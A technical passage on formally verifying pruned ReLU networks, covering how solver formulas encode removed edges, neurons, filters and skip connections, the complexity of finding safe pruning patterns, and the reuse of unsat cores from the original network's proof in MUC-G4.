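Folding is exact only when the neuron is constant. *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (2025) applies the same step to neurons whose output varies a little, replacing each with its average output. The average of $h_2$ over the unit square is 25/48, or about 0.52. With $h_2$ replaced by this number, the network's output never exceeds 1.48, so the property holds, but the output at (1, 0) changes from −0.5 to 0.48. The formula has to contain the changed bias, as it does after fine-tuning.

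### Why the converse fails

Edge pruning can produce networks that node pruning cannot. Removing the edge from $x_1$ to $h_2$ in the small network gives outputs of −0.5 at (0, 0) and 2 at (1, 1). No choice of neurons to delete gives both outputs: deleting $h_2$ gives 0 at (0, 0), deleting $h_1$ gives −0.5 at (1, 1), deleting both gives 0 everywhere, and deleting neither gives 1.5 at (1, 1).

Edge pruning can also express far more patterns than neuron pruning. The network with layers of two, five, five and one neurons, used earlier to compare pruning percentages, has ten hidden neurons and 40 edges. There are 1,024 ways to choose which hidden neurons to delete, and about 1.1 trillion ways to choose which edges to delete. Removing a single edge deletes a neuron only when that edge was the neuron's only way to reach the output, which is true of five of the 40 edges, those leading into the output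 neuron.

Removing many connections can also remove neurons as a side effect. Lastruccio and colleagues counted the binary variables left in their optimization problems, where each variable records the phase of one ReLU. Removing 80% of the neurons cut their number by 78–80%. Removing 80% of the weights cut it by only 13–32%, depending on the network's shape and size, and removing 99% of the weights cut it by 61–98%. They attribute the reduction under weight pruning to neurons that happened to lose all their incoming weights, though some of it may come from neurons that pruning made stable.

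Vysogorets and Kempe measure the same side effect by counting connections. They call a surviving connection inactive if pruning has cut it off from the network's input or output. In LeNet-300-100, a small image classifier, randomly pruning 99% of the weights left about 90% of the surviving connections inactive. SynFlow, a method that removes weights over many rounds, left no inactive connections at the same sparsity. A program that deletes inactive connections still has to account for biases, because a connection cut off from the input can carry a constant from a bias to the output.

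Whether pruning removes single edges or whole neurons also affects what the pruned network can compute. *Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning* (Ferré, Giroire et al., 2026) examines how large a random, untrained network with one hidden layer and no biases must be for pruning alone to make it approximate a single ReLU neuron with error at most $\varepsilon$. The required number of hidden neurons grows at least in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$ if pruning can delete only whole neurons, but a number proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ is enough if it can delete individual weights.

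Each hidden ReLU bends the network's function at a particular place. When pruning deletes whole neurons, the remaining neurons must produce one bend close to the target function's and cancel out their other bends. Deleting individual weights allows finer adjustment, because a sum of selected random weights can come close to almost any desired value.

The weights of a trained network, however, are not random. In *Statistical Mechanical Analysis of Neural Network Pruning*, Acharyya, Chattoraj and colleagues (2020) study networks that have learned to imitate a smaller "teacher" network. They prove that, for one hidden layer with sigmoid activations and under further assumptions, random edge pruning generalizes at least as well as a node-pruning method designed to keep a diverse set of neurons, when both leave the same number of parameters. Their experiments on two image datasets are consistent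 with this result. Node pruning loses some of the teacher's neurons entirely, whereas edge pruning keeps partial information about each. Engineers therefore have a reason to prune edges in patterns that a list of deleted neurons cannot describe, so a verifier for pruned networks needs to accept such patterns.

### Convolution filters

A filter is one of the shared grids of weights in a convolutional layer. Its outputs form a channel, which the formula represents with one neuron per position in the image. Removing the filter deletes all of these neurons. The indicators of edges that share a weight are tied to the same value, because removing a weight removes it at every position. In the layer described earlier, where 784 edges share each weight, removing one filter of 25 weights sets 19,600 indicators to 1.

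Removing a channel, like removing a single neuron, also requires removing its outgoing edges. *DepGraph* (Fang, Ma et al., 2023) explains that removing neuron $k$ from a fully connected network deletes row $k$ of one weight matrix and column $k$ of the next. In a convolutional network, the row corresponds to filter $k$, and the column corresponds to the slice of every filter in the next layer that takes channel $k$ as input. Setting the indicators for those slices to 1 at every position removes the channel's influence exactly.

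If pruning zeroes only the filter, a constant channel remains. This can happen even when the filter has no bias, because many image networks follow each convolution with batch normalization, which after training multiplies each channel by one constant and adds another. Bragagnolo's library merges the two steps into one convolution with the bias

$$b_{\mathrm{fuse}} = \gamma\,\frac{b - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

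where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the channel's stored mean and variance, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are trained constants, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. With $b = 0$ the merged bias is usually still nonzero. *Domino Saliency Metrics* (2022) therefore sets the normalization biases of a pruned channel to zero before removing its parameters.

In *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2018) instead multiply the constant by the sum of the weights applied to the channel and add the product to the next layer's bias. This is exact unless the next layer pads the image with zeros. At the border, a filter is then applied to some zeros in place of the constant, so a single bias for the whole channel is wrong there. Ye and colleagues rely on fine-tuning to correct the error.

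Bragagnolo gives the example of a 3 × 3 channel of constant value $a$, with a one-pixel border of zeros, and a 2 × 2 filter of ones. The filter's output is $a$ at the corners, $2a$ along the sides and $4a$ in the middle. The Simplify library therefore stores a separate bias for each position, which ties the network to one image size. A solver's formula needs no change to handle this, because it already has a fixed number of inputs and a separate constant $b_{k,j}$ for every neuron.

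### Skip connections

A skip connection carries a layer's output past one or more layers and adds it to a later output. In the formula, it is an edge with a fixed weight of 1. Because this weight is not trained, a pruning mask normally has no entry for it, and a program that builds the indicators from the mask will leave the skip connection in place.

Suppose the small network had a skip connection that added $x_1$ to the output of $h_2$, so that $y = h_1 - (h_2 + x_1)$. Deleting $h_2$ alone would leave $y = x_1 + x_2 - x_1 = x_2$, which never exceeds 1. Deleting the whole sum $h_2 + x_1$ would instead leave $y = x_1 + x_2$, which reaches 2. To remove a position from such a sum, the encoder must either cut every edge that leaves the sum at that position, including any further skip connection, or remove everything that enters the sum there, including biases.

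In a deep network, one skip connection often leads to the next, so many layers contribute to the same position. Fang and colleagues find these groups of layers automatically by tracing which parameters depend on one another. *PruneNet* (2020) gives all layers joined by a skip connection a shared mask, because adding channels that no longer line up would slow the network. *Differentiable Network Pruning for Microcontrollers* (2021) also ties the masks, but mentions padding and rearranging the channels as a more cumbersome alternative.

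These requirements come from storage and speed, and do not apply to the formula. If only one of two summed layers loses a channel, the sum for that channel is the other layer's output plus any leftover constant. Bragagnolo's library allows unequal masks by expanding both outputs to their original width before adding them. It does not fold constants through such a sum, because adding a constant to a varying number before a ReLU does not produce a constant.

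### Full width or a smaller network

A node-pruned network can keep its full width, with the removed weights set to zero, or become a smaller dense network without the deleted rows and columns. The smaller version is likely to be the one deployed, because zeros alone save little time on ordinary hardware. In Bragagnolo's tests, the image classifier AlexNet took 7.58 milliseconds per image before pruning, 7.55 after random structured pruning zeroed about half of it, and 2.95 once the library removed the zeros. By the proof above, a verifier may use either version, provided both treat the constants the same way.

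To test whether the choice affects solving, Lastruccio and colleagues pruned neurons from networks with four hidden layers of 126 neurons and solved every pruned model in both forms as a mixed-integer linear program. At 60% sparsity, the full-width version had 2,528 constraints and the smaller one had 1,022. Both had 204 binary variables, because the software that wrote the full-width version detected that a zeroed neuron's sum can take only one value and created no binary variable for its phase.

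The solver, Gurobi, then simplified both versions to the same problem, with about 757 rows and 200 binary variables, in under a tenth of a second. Neither version had a systematic advantage in solving time or the number of branches explored. The 1,506 extra rows were linear constraints that the solver could discard quickly, whereas the search time depends mainly on the undecided phases. Any speedup from node pruning therefore comes from having fewer neurons, regardless of how the program encodes them.

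These were optimization problems for a solver with strong preprocessing, and an SMT solver may need more help. The standard formula gives every neuron an "or", including the zeroed ones. If the encoder has removed a neuron's incoming edges and its bias, the "or" becomes

$$(0 \ge 0 \land h = 0) \;\lor\; (0 < 0 \land h = 0)$$

and since $0 < 0$ is false, simple rewriting reduces it to $h = 0$. If the encoder has cut only the outgoing edges, both sides may remain possible and the solver may branch on them. A full-width encoding should therefore cut the edges on both sides of a deleted neuron, or state $h = 0$ directly in place of its equation and its "or".

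## Leaving the choice of removed connections open to the solver

The formulas so far set each connection's indicator to 0 or 1 in advance, so each formula describes one pruned network. If the indicators are Boolean unknowns instead, a single formula describes every network that pruning could produce. For example, an ACAS Xu network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons each and five outputs, for a total of 13,000 connections. There are about 84.5 million ways to remove at most two of them, and one formula with 13,000 extra Boolean variables covers them all.

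Each edge adds the term $(1-r)\,w\,h$ to a neuron's sum. This term now multiplies two unknowns, the indicator $r$ and the source neuron's output $h$, which linear arithmetic does not allow.

### Replacing the product with linear constraints

Because $r$ is either true or false, the term equals either 0 or $wh$. Let a new variable $p$ stand for the term, and add two implications:

$$r \Rightarrow p = 0, \qquad \neg r \Rightarrow p = w h$$

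If $r$ is true, the left implication sets $p$ to 0 and the right one imposes no constraint. If $r$ is false, only the right one applies, and it sets $p$ to the ordinary term. Both equations are linear, so an SMT solver accepts the implications without rewriting.

In the small network, let $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ be the indicators for the edges from $x_1$ to $h_2$, from $x_2$ to $h_2$ and from $h_2$ to $y$. The other three edges stay. The sums become

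$$z_2 = p_1 + p_2 + 0.5, \qquad y = h_1 + p_3$$

and the constraints on $p_1$ are

```
(assert (=> r1 (= p1 0.0)))
(assert (=> (not r1) (= p1 x1)))
```

with similar pairs for $p_2$ and $p_3$, whose unpruned values are $-x_2$ and $-h_2$.

Kovásznai, Kiss and Mlinkó (2023), in *Formal verification for quantized neural networks*, distinguish an indicator constraint, "if $l$ then $C$", from a reified constraint, "$l$ if and only if $C$". The reified constraint $r \Leftrightarrow p = 0$ would be wrong here, because a connection that stays also contributes 0 whenever its source neuron outputs 0. The formula would then exclude every input with $x_1 = 0$ unless the edge from $x_1$ to $h_2$ was removed, and could miss a counterexample among those inputs.

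Mixed-integer solvers traditionally use inequalities instead, with $r$ as a number that is 0 or 1. Suppose that $L \le wh \le U$. Then the constraints are

$$L(1-r) \le p \le U(1-r)$$
$$wh - U r \le p \le wh - L r$$

With $r = 0$, the second line reads $wh \le p \le wh$, so $p = wh$, and the first line only repeats the known bounds. With $r = 1$, the first line reads $0 \le p \le 0$, so $p = 0$, and the second line becomes $wh - U \le 0 \le wh - L$, which holds because $L \le wh \le U$. The inequalities are therefore as exact as the implications. They also constrain $p$ in a linear program while $r$ is still undecided, whereas an implication has no effect until the solver fixes $r$. This is the McCormick linearization, which *Efficient and Robust Mixed-Integer Optimization Methods for Training Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2021) applies to products of unknown weights and unknown activations.

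The bounds have to hold for every pattern that the solver may choose, and bounds from the original network may not. Lastruccio and colleagues prove that removing weights never widens the ranges from interval arithmetic, but a narrower range can extend past the end of the old one. Suppose that $x_1$ lies between 0.5 and 1 in the small network. The original $z_2$ then ranges from 0 to 1.5, but without the edge from $x_1$ it ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. If the encoder keeps the old lower bound of 0, the formula for the pruned network permits only inputs with $x_2 \le 0.5$. The output on those inputs is at most 1.5, so the solver "proves" the property, although the real pruned network outputs 2 at (1, 1). The remedy is to let each removable term also be zero:

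$$L = \sum_i \min(0,\; w_i l_i,\; w_i u_i) + b, \qquad U = \sum_i \max(0,\; w_i l_i,\; w_i u_i) + b$$

The encoder needs only one indicator per neuron to let the solver remove whole neurons. The indicator multiplies the neuron's output before any outgoing edge uses it. An ACAS Xu network then needs 300 indicators instead of one for each of its 13,000 connections.

The linearization relies on the indicator having only two values. If the solver could also adjust the remaining weights, each term would multiply two real unknowns. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) studies verification when each weight may vary within an interval. This problem is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, even if the intervals are very narrow and the neurons have no activation function. The proof requires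 some weights to appear on two edges, as they do in convolutional layers. Unless ∃ℝ, the complexity class of such problems, equals NP, no mixed-integer linear encoding of polynomial size exists. The linear encoding therefore lets a solver choose connections only when the remaining weights are fixed.

*Mathematical Programming Models for Exact and Interpretable Formulation of Neural Networks* (Ataei, Hasaj and colleagues, 2025) describes its model, which trains and prunes a network at once, as a mixed-integer linear program. But from the second layer on, the equation for a neuron's sum multiplies an unknown weight by an unknown activation. The model also has a binary switch for each hidden layer. Switching a layer off sets all its weights and outputs to zero and forces every deeper hidden layer off too, so the network's output becomes constant.

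### Limiting how many connections go

A cardinality constraint limits the number of true indicators, for example to at most one:

```
(assert (<= (+ (ite r1 1.0 0.0) (ite r2 1.0 0.0) (ite r3 1.0 0.0)) 1.0))
```

Here `ite` means "if-then-else", and the constraint is linear. A pure SAT solver has no arithmetic, so it needs a Boolean version of the constraint. *In Search for a SAT-friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture* (Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses sequential counters, which add variables for a running count. The number of these variables is proportional to the number of indicators times the limit.

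To check that a network tolerates any small amount of pruning, the engineer should constrain the solver to remove at most $K$ connections. The constraint should be at least $K$ removed connections when the goal is to find a pruning pattern worth using, because otherwise the solver can return the unpruned network.

### Removing more can restore safety

The three indicators in the small network give eight patterns, where 1 means that the edge is gone:

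| $x_1$ to $h_2$ | $x_2$ to $h_2$ | $h_2$ to $y$ | Largest $y$ | $y \le 1.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | Holds |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Fails |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Holds |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | Holds |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Fails |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Fails |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Fails |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Fails |

Three patterns are safe and five are not. Removing the edge from $x_1$ to $h_2$ breaks the property, but also removing the edge from $x_2$ to $h_2$ restores it, because the first edge raises $h_2$ and the second lowers it.

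In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) describe the same effect in the search for circuits, which are parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour on their own. They call a condition monotonic if it stays true whenever the circuit gains components. In their example of a non-monotonic condition, the network combines six components by exclusive or (XOR), under which two equal bits cancel, and outputs $x_2$. A circuit with one component that computes $x_2$ and two that compute $x_1$ is correct, because the two copies of $x_1$ cancel. Removing one copy makes the circuit wrong, but removing both makes it correct again.

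Safety is not, in general, monotonic in the set of removed connections. A solver therefore cannot infer that removing more connections from an unsafe network leaves it unsafe, or that restoring connections to a safe network keeps it safe.

### Is every permitted pattern safe?

Let $C(r)$ be the condition that a permitted pattern must meet, and let $f_r$ be the network with pattern $r$. To check all permitted patterns together, the solver looks for a solution of

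$$C(r) \land P(x) \land \neg Q(f_r(x))$$

in which both $r$ and $x$ are unknown. UNSAT proves the property for every permitted pattern. SAT gives an unsafe pattern together with an input on which it fails. In the small network, if $C$ allows at most one removal, the solver can answer with the removal of the edge from $x_1$ to $h_2$ and the input (1, 1).

$C$ need not be a count. Suppose it says that the edge from $h_2$ to $y$ must stay and that the edge from $x_1$ to $h_2$ may go only if the edge from $x_2$ to $h_2$ goes too:

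$$\neg r_3 \land (r_1 \Rightarrow r_2)$$

This admits exactly the three safe patterns, so the answer is UNSAT, and one proof covers three networks.

The problem stays in NP, because the solver can guess the pattern along with the ReLU phases. The search can still take much longer in practice, since the solver may have to branch on the unknown indicators as well as on the phases.

### Is there a safe pattern?

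An engineer who wants to prune the network usually needs just one pattern that is safe on all inputs:

$$\exists r\; \big(C(r) \land \forall x\; (P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f_r(x)))\big)$$

Here "for all inputs" comes after the choice of pattern, so this is not an ordinary satisfiability query. QF_LRA cannot express the statement directly because the logic is quantifier-free ("QF"). Replacing $\neg Q$ with $Q$ in the earlier query gives the wrong answer. The solver could then remove all three edges, choose the input (0, 0), where the output is 0, and report SAT, although the same pattern fails at (1, 1).

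The question is also harder in theory. Problems that ask for a choice that works against every response typically belong to the class $\Sigma_2^P$, one level above NP. Wurm places a related problem in this class, that of repairing a network to satisfy its specification by changing at most $k$ weights, each to a value from a finite list. Pruning is similar, but each weight can only keep its old value or become zero.

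Wurm proves that finding a backdoor trigger is among the hardest problems in $\Sigma_2^P$, but leaves open whether repair is too. A trigger is a patch of fixed input values that forces one classification whatever the rest of the input is. The proof uses triggers made of zeros and ones, so it carries over to pruning. Each trigger value can be supplied by a removable edge of weight 1 from a neuron that always outputs 1. The edge delivers 1 if kept and 0 if removed, so choosing which edges to remove amounts to choosing a trigger. Finding a safe pruning pattern is therefore $\Sigma_2^P$-complete, at least when the question specifies which edges may be removed. As Wurm explains for triggers, this means that no method can settle every case with a polynomial number of calls to a verifier unless the polynomial hierarchy, the sequence of complexity classes that includes NP and $\Sigma_2^P$, collapses.

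A loop can still solve many individual cases. It keeps a list of counterexamples, empty at first, and repeats three steps:

1. **Propose.** Ask a solver for a pattern that satisfies $C$ and gives an acceptable output on every input in the list. If there is none, stop, because no permitted pattern is safe.
2. **Verify.** Write the proposed pattern into the formula as constants and verify that one network. If the answer is UNSAT, stop, because the pattern is safe.
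3. **Learn.** If the answer is SAT, add the counterexample $x^*$ to the list and the constraint $Q(f_r(x^*))$ to the proposal formula. Then return to the first step.

The new constraint is a copy of the network with $x^*$ as its fixed input and the indicators as unknowns. It never excludes a safe pattern, since a safe pattern has to handle $x^*$ correctly. It excludes the pattern that just failed, and the number of patterns is finite, so the loop ends if the verifier always reaches an answer. If the verifier times out on a pattern, the program can block that pattern and continue, but running out of proposals then no longer proves that no safe pattern exists.

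Suppose that an engineer wants to remove at least one of the three edges, and the solver first proposes the edge from $h_2$ to $y$. The verifier returns (1, 1), where the output is 2. At this input $h_1$ is 2, and the sum in $h_2$ depends only on the pattern. Counting a true indicator as 1, the new constraint is

$$2 - (1 - r_3)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(r_2 - r_1 + 0.5) \le 1.6$$

It holds only if $r_3$ is 0 and the ReLU outputs at least 0.4, which excludes $r_1 = 1$ with $r_2 = 0$. This is the condition $\neg r_3 \land (r_1 \Rightarrow r_2)$ again, so one counterexample eliminates all five unsafe patterns. The next proposal must be safe, and the verifier confirms it. Any other counterexample would have eliminated the same patterns, because all five fail on exactly the inputs with $x_1 + x_2 > 1.6$.

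If the program had blocked only the failed pattern each time, it might have needed six proposals. It could have missed a solution if it had blocked every pattern that removes at least as much as a failed one. For example, if a proposal to remove only the edge from $x_1$ to $h_2$ had failed, the program would have ruled out the safe removal of both incoming edges.

To find the largest number of edges that can be removed safely, the engineer can raise $K$ in "at least $K$" until no removal pattern is left, keeping the counterexamples from earlier rounds. In the small network, the largest number is two.

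### Published uses

The encodings and the loop combine standard techniques, but nobody appears to have published a verifier that applies them to pruning patterns. The closest implementation is in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025), which considers an attacker who flips a limited number of bits in one stored weight. For weights that a faster analysis cannot prove safe, it builds a mixed-integer program with a binary variable for each value the attacker could give each weight. A weight is intact if all its variables are 0. Removing a single edge would be the special case in which zero is the only alternative value. The program checks every permitted attack, just as the query over all patterns does.

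Hardware faults can also have the same effect as pruning. *Towards Enhancing Fault Tolerance in Neural Networks* (2019) uses binary masks to model weights and neuron outputs that are stuck at 0, and tests a random selection of these faults. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit* (2019) treats a neuron failure as a kind of weight failure and seeks a high-probability bound on the extra loss. An UNSAT answer to the query over all patterns would prove safety for every combination of up to $K$ faults, which neither approach does.

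Work on binarized networks, whose weights are mostly 1 or −1, uses similar constraints but does not let the solver choose which connections to remove. Narodytska and colleagues allow zero weights to make the formulas smaller. Training sets a weight to zero if its underlying value is below a threshold, so the solver receives the zeros as constants. Kovásznai and colleagues likewise verify networks with weights of −1, 0 and 1 after training.

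Mixed-integer training lets the solver choose which weights are zero. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, describes a model in which each weight is an unknown with the value −1, 0 or 1, and new variables replace the products. The solver looks for weights that fit a finite set of training examples, much as the propose step looks for a pattern that works on a finite list of counterexamples. Both formulas grow as examples or counterexamples are added. In *Efficient and Robust Mixed-Integer Optimization Methods for Training Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, the number of integer variables grows in proportion to the number of training examples. Fitting the training examples doesn't prove anything about other inputs, so a verification step would still have to follow.

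Other pruning methods use binary choices without any safety condition. *Task-Aware Hybrid QUBO Optimization for Structured Neural Network Pruning* (2026) gives each filter a variable that is 1 if pruning removes that filter, and requires exactly $K$ removals, chosen to preserve task performance.

*Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) is closer to a search for a safe network. It frees small sets of weights, uses a solver to find values that meet a specification, and moves to larger sets if necessary. With $n$ weights there can be $\binom{n}{k}$ sets of size $k$ to try, so the paper suggests searching greedily or changing only the last layer.

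Hadad and colleagues have implemented a loop that chooses which components of a network to keep. It first tests the removal of single components, then of pairs and so on, and records each removal that breaks the required condition. A solver proposes the smallest set that includes at least one component from every recorded removal, and the verifier α,β-CROWN checks whether the network meets the condition when only that set is kept. In experiments on image classifiers with removals of up to three components, the verifier confirmed some of these proposals.

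If the condition is monotonic, a confirmed proposal is the smallest possible circuit. Hadad and colleagues obtain monotonicity, under a further assumption, by requiring the circuit to work for every value that the removed components could take over a range of inputs. Pruning fixes those values at zero, so their guarantee does not cover pruning. On the three edges of the small network, the loop would record two harmful single removals, the edge from $x_1$ to $h_2$ and the edge from $h_2$ to $y$. It would propose keeping both, the verifier would confirm this, and the loop would stop after removing one edge, even though it could safely remove two.

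## Reusing the original network's proof after pruning

A pruned network shares most of its equations with the original, so many of the contradictions that closed branches in the search that proved a property of the original probably still hold. Li and Li's method, MUC-G4, saves these contradictions, rechecks each one on the pruned network, and searches again only where a check fails, rather than verifying the pruned network from scratch.

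The incremental mode in existing SMT solvers does not cover pruning. Ugare and colleagues note that solvers such as Z3 and cvc5 reuse results they have already derived when the user adds or deletes constraints, but not when the constraints themselves change. Removing an edge changes a coefficient in the equation for a neuron's sum, so anything the solver derived from that equation may now be false.

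### From contradictory paths to minimal cores

On the original network, the solver builds the usual search tree. Each path from the root to a leaf is a list of phases, for example "$a$ inactive, $b$ inactive, $c$ active" for three neurons. The leaf is UNSAT if the linear program with those phases has no solution. Often only some of the phases cause the contradiction. An unsat core is a contradictory subset of the constraints, and it is minimal if removing any single constraint ends the contradiction. The cores that MUC-G4 stores contain only phases, because every check includes the network's equations, the input bounds and the negated property.

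To shrink a path, the solver leaves out one phase and solves the linear program again. If there is still no solution, the phase stays out; otherwise it goes back in. In Li and Li's illustration, a path fixes the phases of three neurons. The solver finds that the third is unnecessary, then the second, which leaves a core containing only the first neuron's inactive phase. One pass through the phases makes the core minimal, though a different order of removal might have produced a smaller one.

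Solving a linear program for every phase takes time. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli et al., 2025) describes a verifier that instead extracts the core from the proof of the contradiction. If a linear program has no solution, a version of Farkas' lemma guarantees that some weighted sum of its constraints is impossible, and the solver can output the weights. The contradiction does not use constraints with weight zero. In the small network, consider the branch where $h_2$ is active and the solver is looking for $y > 1.6$. Adding up the equations gives $y = 2x_2 - 0.5 \le 1.5$, which contradicts $y > 1.6$. The sum uses $h_2 = z_2$, which is true only when $h_2$ is active, so "$h_2$ active" belongs in the core.

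Each core also gives the SAT engine a new clause. If "$a$ inactive, $c$ active" is a core, then every counterexample must satisfy "$a$ is active or $c$ is inactive", and the solver never again enters a branch that violates this clause. This is conflict-driven clause learning, which SAT solvers used long before neural network verification. Shorter cores make stronger clauses because, with $n$ undecided neurons, a core of $k$ phases rules out $2^{n-k}$ of the $2^n$ combinations. In the smallest network that Li and Li tested, which has 20 hidden neurons, a full path of 20 phases rules out one combination, while a core of three rules out 131,072. MUC-G4 extracts each core as soon as it finds a contradictory path, so the cores shorten the search on the original network as well.

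### Cores found under the relaxation

MUC-G4 can solve a linear program before every phase is fixed. It applies the triangle relaxation to the unstable neurons that the path has not decided, so the cores it finds are contradictions of a relaxed formula. Li and Li prove that they are also contradictions of the exact formula, because the relaxed formula allows every solution that the exact one does.

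A core that is minimal under the linear program's relaxation of the undecided neurons may not be minimal under the exact formula. For example, the relaxation is too loose to prove the property $y \ge -0.6$ of the small network, so the solver branches on $h_2$ and finds two cores, "$h_2$ active" and "$h_2$ inactive". Neither phase is necessary under the exact formula, which is already contradictory because the property holds. This doesn't affect correctness, because a core with an unnecessary phase still contradicts the formula.

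If the relaxed formula has a solution that is not a real counterexample, MUC-G4 picks a relaxed neuron and restores its exact behaviour by adding

$$(z \ge 0 \Rightarrow h \le z) \;\land\; (z < 0 \Rightarrow h \le 0)$$

Together with the lower sides of the triangle, $h \ge z$ and $h \ge 0$, these conditions leave only the ReLU line. To choose the neuron, Li and Li compute $|u + l| / (u + |l|)$ from each neuron's bounds. The score is 0 if the bounds are symmetric about zero and close to 1 if the neuron is nearly stable. They favour neurons with balanced bounds because they expect deciding these to tighten the relaxation most. In the small network, $h_2$ scores 0.5 before pruning and 0 after it loses the edge from $x_1$, so pruning can change the branching order of a fresh search.

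### Rechecking the cores

After the indicators for the removed edges are set in the pruned network's formula, MUC-G4 checks the cores one at a time. For each core, it fixes the phases in the core and solves the new formula. If there is no solution, the core still holds, and the solver can skip every branch that contains it. If there is a solution, the solver searches those branches again. It returns SAT if it finds a counterexample, and UNSAT if every core still holds or no reopened branch contains a counterexample. If the original search left some branches undecided, MUC-G4 checks those first.

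The small network and the property $y \le 1.6$ illustrate both outcomes. The example assumes that the solver does not use the relaxation, because the relaxation would prove the property for the original network at the root and leave no phases to store. Without it, the linear program has no equation for the output of $h_2$ until a branch fixes the phase of $h_2$. Since $h_1$ is active on every input, the tree has two leaves and the proof has two cores, "$h_2$ active" and "$h_2$ inactive". Removing the edge from $x_1$ to $h_2$ changes $z_2$ to $0.5 - x_2$.

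With $h_2$ active, the output is still at most 1.5, so the core for that case is still valid. With $h_2$ inactive, the linear program has a solution such as (1, 1), where the output is 2. All phases are now fixed, so this is a real counterexample and the answer is SAT.

The surviving core is still contradictory after pruning, but for a different reason. In the original network, the contradiction followed from the equations and the bound $x_2 \le 1$. The same weighted sum on the pruned network gives only $y = x_1 + 2x_2 - 0.5 \le 2.5$, which does not contradict $y > 1.6$. The new contradiction also needs the inequality $x_2 \le 0.5$, which holds because $h_2$ is active. A verifier that reused the old weights would therefore have rejected a valid core, whereas solving a new linear program can find other weights.

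### Why the cores cover every input

Any input to the pruned network gives each neuron a phase, and these phases determine one path down the original tree. At every branching point, the path follows the side that matches the neuron's phase. The path contains a core, either extracted at its own leaf or extracted earlier and used to skip that leaf. If that core is contradictory for the pruned network, no input with those phases violates the property. So if every core remains contradictory, no input is a counterexample.

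This argument still holds when pruning moves an input to a different leaf. For example, the input (1, 1) belonged to the "$h_2$ active" leaf in the original network and belongs to the "$h_2$ inactive" leaf in the pruned one. The tree covers all inputs because it includes both phases at each branching point, whatever the weights are. Ugare and colleagues prove that, for any tree of phase choices, verifying the property at all the leaves is equivalent to verifying it outright.

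Pruning can make a stable neuron unstable, and the tree has no branching points for neurons that were stable in the original network. The verifier therefore has to recompute the bounds before it rechecks the cores, since the old bounds could wrongly exclude a counterexample. The solver can then relax or branch on the newly unstable neurons, as it does with other undecided neurons.

Even when all the cores remain valid, reusing them may be slower than starting a new search. Removing the same edge leaves both cores for $y \ge -0.6$ valid, so two linear programs prove the property. But pruning also narrows the range of $z_2$, which makes the triangle relaxation tight enough to prove $y \ge -0.5$ without branching, so a new search would need only one linear program.

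### When a core fails

The property may still hold when a core fails, because the solution may exist only in the relaxed formula. MUC-G4 then searches with the core's phases fixed and the other neurons open, and has to consider every branch that contains the core, including those the original search skipped because of it. Short cores are riskier because they rule out more combinations. In a network with 20 undecided neurons, a core of three phases rules out up to 131,072 combinations if it survives and can reopen as many if it fails, although other cores may still rule out some of them.

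Li and Li do not discuss cores that mention a removed neuron, but the indicator formula can handle them because it keeps that neuron's variables. If pruning has cut all the incoming edges, the neuron's sum equals its bias, which fixes its phase. If the bias is zero or positive, the neuron is active on every input. "Active" then adds nothing to a core, so the solver in effect checks only the rest of that core. A core that contains "inactive" remains unsatisfiable and needs no check, because that phase is now impossible. A negative bias reverses the two cases.

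Deleting $h_2$ from the small network, for example, removes all three of its edges and leaves $z_2 = 0.5$. $h_2$ can no longer be inactive, so the "$h_2$ inactive" core remains unsatisfiable. The "$h_2$ active" core becomes satisfiable at (1, 1), where the output is 2. Pruning only the edge from $x_1$ gave the same counterexample, but the solver found it under the "$h_2$ inactive" core.

If the encoder dropped the removed neuron's variables to make the network smaller, the verifier can treat the neuron as always active. It deletes "active" from the cores that contain it and discards the cores that contain "inactive". The remaining cores still cover every input, because this keeps one side of each branch on that neuron. If the encoder cut only the outgoing edges, both phases remain possible, and the solver has to check the cores on both sides even though the neuron no longer affects the output.

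### When the original network had a counterexample

If the answer for the original network was SAT, the record instead contains the counterexample, the path that led to it, the cores found before it, and the branches that the solver never reached. MUC-G4 first checks whether the old counterexample still violates the property on the pruned network. If it does, the answer is SAT. If not, the solver looks for another counterexample on the same path, then searches the unexplored branches from nearest to farthest, and finally rechecks the old cores.

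For example, the property $y \le 1.4$ fails on the small network at (1, 1), where the output is 1.5 and $h_2$ is active. Suppose the solver tried "$h_2$ active" first and stopped when it found this counterexample. Removing the edge from $x_1$ to $h_1$ lowers the output at (1, 1) to 0.5, so the old counterexample no longer works. With $h_2$ active, the output of the pruned network is at most 1, so this branch contains no counterexample. In the unexplored branch, where $h_2$ is inactive, $y = x_2$, which is also at most 1. The answer is therefore UNSAT, and the property holds after pruning.

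The original search helps less in this case because the solver found few cores before it stopped. A proof for the pruned network also has to cover everything that search left unexplored.

### The pruning experiment

Li and Li tested MUC-G4 on pruned networks that classify 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits from MNIST. They trained eight networks, five with two hidden layers of 10, 15, 20, 50 or 100 neurons each, and three with 3, 6 or 12 layers of 15 neurons. They removed 20% of the edges from each network and checked each pruned network for local robustness around four images with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, which gives 32 problems. The baseline was the same combination of a SAT solver and a linear programming solver, without the reused cores.

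They measured how many of the original network's cores were still contradictory after pruning:

| Cores still valid | Share of values |
|---|---|
| 80–100% | 47.2% |
| 60–80% | 11.1% |
| 40–60% | 13.9% |
| 20–40% | 11.1% |
| 0–20% | 16.7% |

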